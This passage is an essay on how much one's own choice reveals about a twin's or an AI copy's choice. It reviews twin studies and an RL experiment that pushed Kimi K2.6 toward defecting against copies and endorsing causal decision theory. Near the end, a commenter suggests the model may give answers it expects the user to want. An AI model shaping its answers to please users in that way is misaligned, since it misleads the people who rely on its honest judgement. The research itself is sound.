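| Sensitivity to unfairness from human proposers | 0.54 | 0.20 | 32% |

The figures from 2024 are imprecise. The correlation between identical twins' initial ideas of a fair offer could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.79. The result on speed of adjustment matters most for copies, because it suggests that identical twins tend to change at similar rates when they have similar experiences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Born for fairness*, put the genetic contribution to rejecting unfair offers at 24–35%.

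The trust game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the ultimatum game is, because one player can send money that is multiplied on the way, and the other then decides how much to return. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2008), in *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, reported two independent twin studies, one in Sweden and one in the United States, and concluded that genes influence both decisions. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence in a sample of 1,012 people, but they measured how trusting people's beliefs were, not how they played.

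A public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma in which many players each decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, had twins decide how much to give both with and without knowing what the others gave. Genes explained relatively little of the variation, but more when the twins knew that the others had given a lot. For an evidential reasoner who knows the others' contributions, C is zero, so people's choices can reflect their genes most strongly when those choices are no evidence about the other players.

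### What a twin can learn from their own choice

All of these correlations describe what an outside observer could predict. To compare them with C, suppose that lowest acceptable offers follow a bell curve and that a proposer makes an offer which half of all people would accept. For an observer who knows nothing else about the pair, a correlation of *r* in the lowest acceptable offers then gives

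C = (2/π) × arcsin(*r*),

with accepting in place of cooperating. For Wallace and colleagues' identical twins, this is about 0.26, and the twins respond alike 63% of the time. If the same figure held for cooperation, it would be more than enough for Carlsmith's game but only half of what the survival game requires. To reach 0.5, the correlation would have to be 0.71.

A twin who is deciding may know things about herself that the observer doesn't. Suppose Anna's answer depends on a lifelong habit, which her sister partly shares, and on her mood that day, which her sister doesn't. The observer knows neither, so he can learn something about the habit, and therefore about her sister's answer, from Anna's answer. If Anna already knows her habit, her own answer gives her no further evidence about her sister's, so her C is zero even though the observer's correlation is still 0.39.

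Anna's C could also be higher than the observer's figure. The correlation in the study reflects whatever made the twins' answers vary, including moods and misunderstandings. If Anna and her sister face a twin prisoner's dilemma, have learned decision theory from the same books, and haven't decided yet, Anna's conclusion may be strong evidence of what her sister will conclude. Anna's C in that case can't be estimated from twin studies, because the participants weren't reasoning about their twins.

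In the online discussion *Should you cooperate with your almost identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma?*, one participant suggests a test of whether you and your twin think alike. The test is whether you can be confident that your twin could solve a maths problem in twenty seconds if you can solve it in ten, and would at least dislike something you hate. If the twin passes, the participant would cooperate, because a twin who favours cooperation somewhat less would probably still choose it. But the test mostly measures how predictable the twin is, not how much you can learn about the twin's choice from your own.

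### Twins who play with each other

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had twins play a prisoner's dilemma to test whether more closely related players cooperate more. Identical twins cooperated with each other more than fraternal twins did. The study measured how often twins cooperated, not C, and affection could explain the difference without any reasoning about similarity. To separate these explanations, each twin could also play a game in which they choose whether to give money to the other, who has no choice to make. Affection would still be a reason to give, but a link between the twins' decisions would not, because only one of them is deciding.

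*Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* involved 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated siblings of the same age. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions both individually and while trying to match their sibling's answers. Identical twins agreed more than either of the other groups. Answers popular with all children would raise agreement in every group, so they can't easily explain the difference. However, the study measured agreement, and its task resembled the correlation game, where both players want to match, more than a prisoner's dilemma.

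### How instances of a language model diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The program that runs the model usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. Two instances with the same weights and prompt start with the same probabilities, but their inputs differ as soon as the program draws different tokens for them. If their prompts differ, they diverge before writing anything.

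Given the same prompt, both instances have the same overall probability *p* of cooperating. One instance's choice is evidence about the other's only to someone who doesn't know *p*, and a footnote in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026) shows how strong that evidence is. Let *m* be the average value of *p* according to the instance's beliefs. Then

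C = variance of *p* ÷ [*m* × (1 − *m*)].

The denominator is the variance of the act, so C is the share of the uncertainty about the act that comes from not knowing *p*. C is zero if the instance is certain that *p* is 50%, and 1 if it is certain that *p* is either 0 or 100% but doesn't know which.

Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time before some training and never afterwards. An instance that considers itself equally likely to be the trained or the untrained version has a C of 0.90. Introspection probably would not reveal *p*, according to the post, which suggests that readers try to estimate how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors.

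### Training a model against itself

The experiment in the post used Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The experimenters trained it by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. They wrote 32 one-round games in which Kimi plays against another instance with the same weights and prompt. In some games, the instances run fishing boats or market stalls and decide whether to hold back. In others, the dilemma is less obvious. For example, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating.

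Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A lone cooperator loses 1. A lone defector gets 2 in half of the games and 10 in the other half. The prompts never use terms such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation.

For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses. They scored each one by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. The table shows the scores in a game where a lone defector gets 2 points.

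| Cooperators among the 16 | A cooperator's score | A defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whenever the group is mixed, defectors score about 1.13 more than cooperators, so the training makes defection more likely. The group average falls at the same time, but the training doesn't compare averages between groups. If all 16 responses make the same choice, their scores are equal and the training has no effect on that choice, so a group of cooperators is not pushed toward defection until one of them defects.

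This resembles how a causal decision theory (CDT) agent reasons. The responses in a group all come from the same weights, so each choice is scored against opponents with the same *p*, just as a CDT agent uses the same *p* to evaluate both acts. Training then lowers *p* for every instance, and no individual score reflects that loss.

A commenter gives a simpler example based on Newcomb's problem, in which a model takes only one box with probability *p* and its reward is 10*p*, minus 1 if it takes only one box. When *p* is 0.9, taking one box earns 8 and taking both earns 9. Training therefore favours taking both boxes, which pushes *p*, and with it the reward, towards zero. According to the post, Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that in settings like these, a broad class of RL agents can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT if they explore enough.

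Rewarding instances for their combined points can also teach cooperation. In the game where a lone defector gets 2 points, the combined points are 2 if both instances cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Another method is to make small random changes to the weights, let each version play against copies of itself, and keep the versions that score highest. In the same game, a version's average score equals its *p*, so the most cooperative versions are kept. This method compares whole policies, much as an updateless copy does, whereas the experimenters' method compared acts.

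### What Kimi did before and after

The experimenters trained Kimi for 70 steps, until the results settled. They published one response each from steps 1, 35 and 70 for a game in which two market stalls either hold their prices or cut them. At step 1, Kimi first reasoned that cutting prices was better whatever the other stall did. It then considered that the other vendor was an identical instance, concluded that the two would choose alike, and held its price. It also held its price at step 35. At step 70, it again noted that the other vendor was the same model, but it concluded that both would recognise the advantage of cutting prices, and it cut its own.

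One commenter said that Kimi's average reward fell from 0.95 before training to 0.001 afterwards, and that the training had therefore gone badly wrong. Others replied that RL theory predicts this drop when copies compete. The trained model would do better than the untrained one against any fixed opponent, but it now plays against copies that have changed in the same way.

The experiment measured how often Kimi cooperated and which decision theories it endorsed, but not C.

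Defecting isn't always a sign of CDT in these games, either. In half of them, a lone defector gets 10. If two instances in such a game each cooperate with probability *p*, and their draws are independent, each expects 9*p* − 8*p*² points. This is highest when *p* is 9/16, so the best shared policy is to defect about 44% of the time. Each instance then expects about 2.5 points, instead of the 1 it would get if both always cooperated.

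This also affects a safeguard that the post suggests. A developer could train or instruct the model to work out and follow the policy it would want every instance with the same prompt to follow. According to the post, such a model would cooperate every time, so the training would have no defection to reinforce. But that is right only for the games where a lone defector gets 2. In the others, the best shared policy includes some defection, which the training would reinforce. The experimenters recognise this problem for a game where a lone defector gets 4 and the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. They suggest giving the model an external source of random numbers, so that it can follow such a policy without learning to randomise internally.

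### Changes in attitude

The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory in general. When asked for the correct theory in 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT after training as before. Before training, its answers had mostly favored FDT, UDT and related theories over EDT.

The experimenters also used DTBench, a set of decision-theory questions that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Each answer to its 130 questions about attitudes can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, two moved the other way, and one moved from neither to CDT only. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to CDT. Only three of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and eight involved several parties, so the change extended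 well beyond the kind of game that Kimi had trained on.

These results come from one answer per question, so they can miss changes in how often Kimi gives each answer. In one question, Kimi is told that taking one box in Newcomb's problem was about nine times as popular as taking two among LessWrong users in 2013, and is asked whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT. The experimenters sampled this question about 1,000 times before training and again afterwards. Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time before and 25.4% after, but the benchmark counted its answer as EDT both times. If all the other answers were EDT, two instances reading this question would have agreed 79% of the time before training and 62% after.

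The experimenters think that Kimi learned to reason like a CDT agent in the games and that this carried over to abstract questions. One commenter adds that Kimi may simply associate CDT with acts that people call defection. Another doubts that a model has a single preference among decision theories, and suspects that it gives the answer it expects the user to want. The experimenters say they have shown only that the effect is possible, in a very simple setting designed to make it easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on such games directly, and they can't estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary training, where other parts of the training might override it. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, models from two other companies, each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

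The follow-up questions also show how much a prompt can change the answers of two instances with the same weights. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never said yes, before or after training. In its reasoning, the mention of LessWrong led it back to the arguments for cooperating, and it seemed to persuade itself that they were right. Two trained instances given these different questions would therefore usually disagree about whether cooperating is rational. Two given the first question would agree about 82% of the time.
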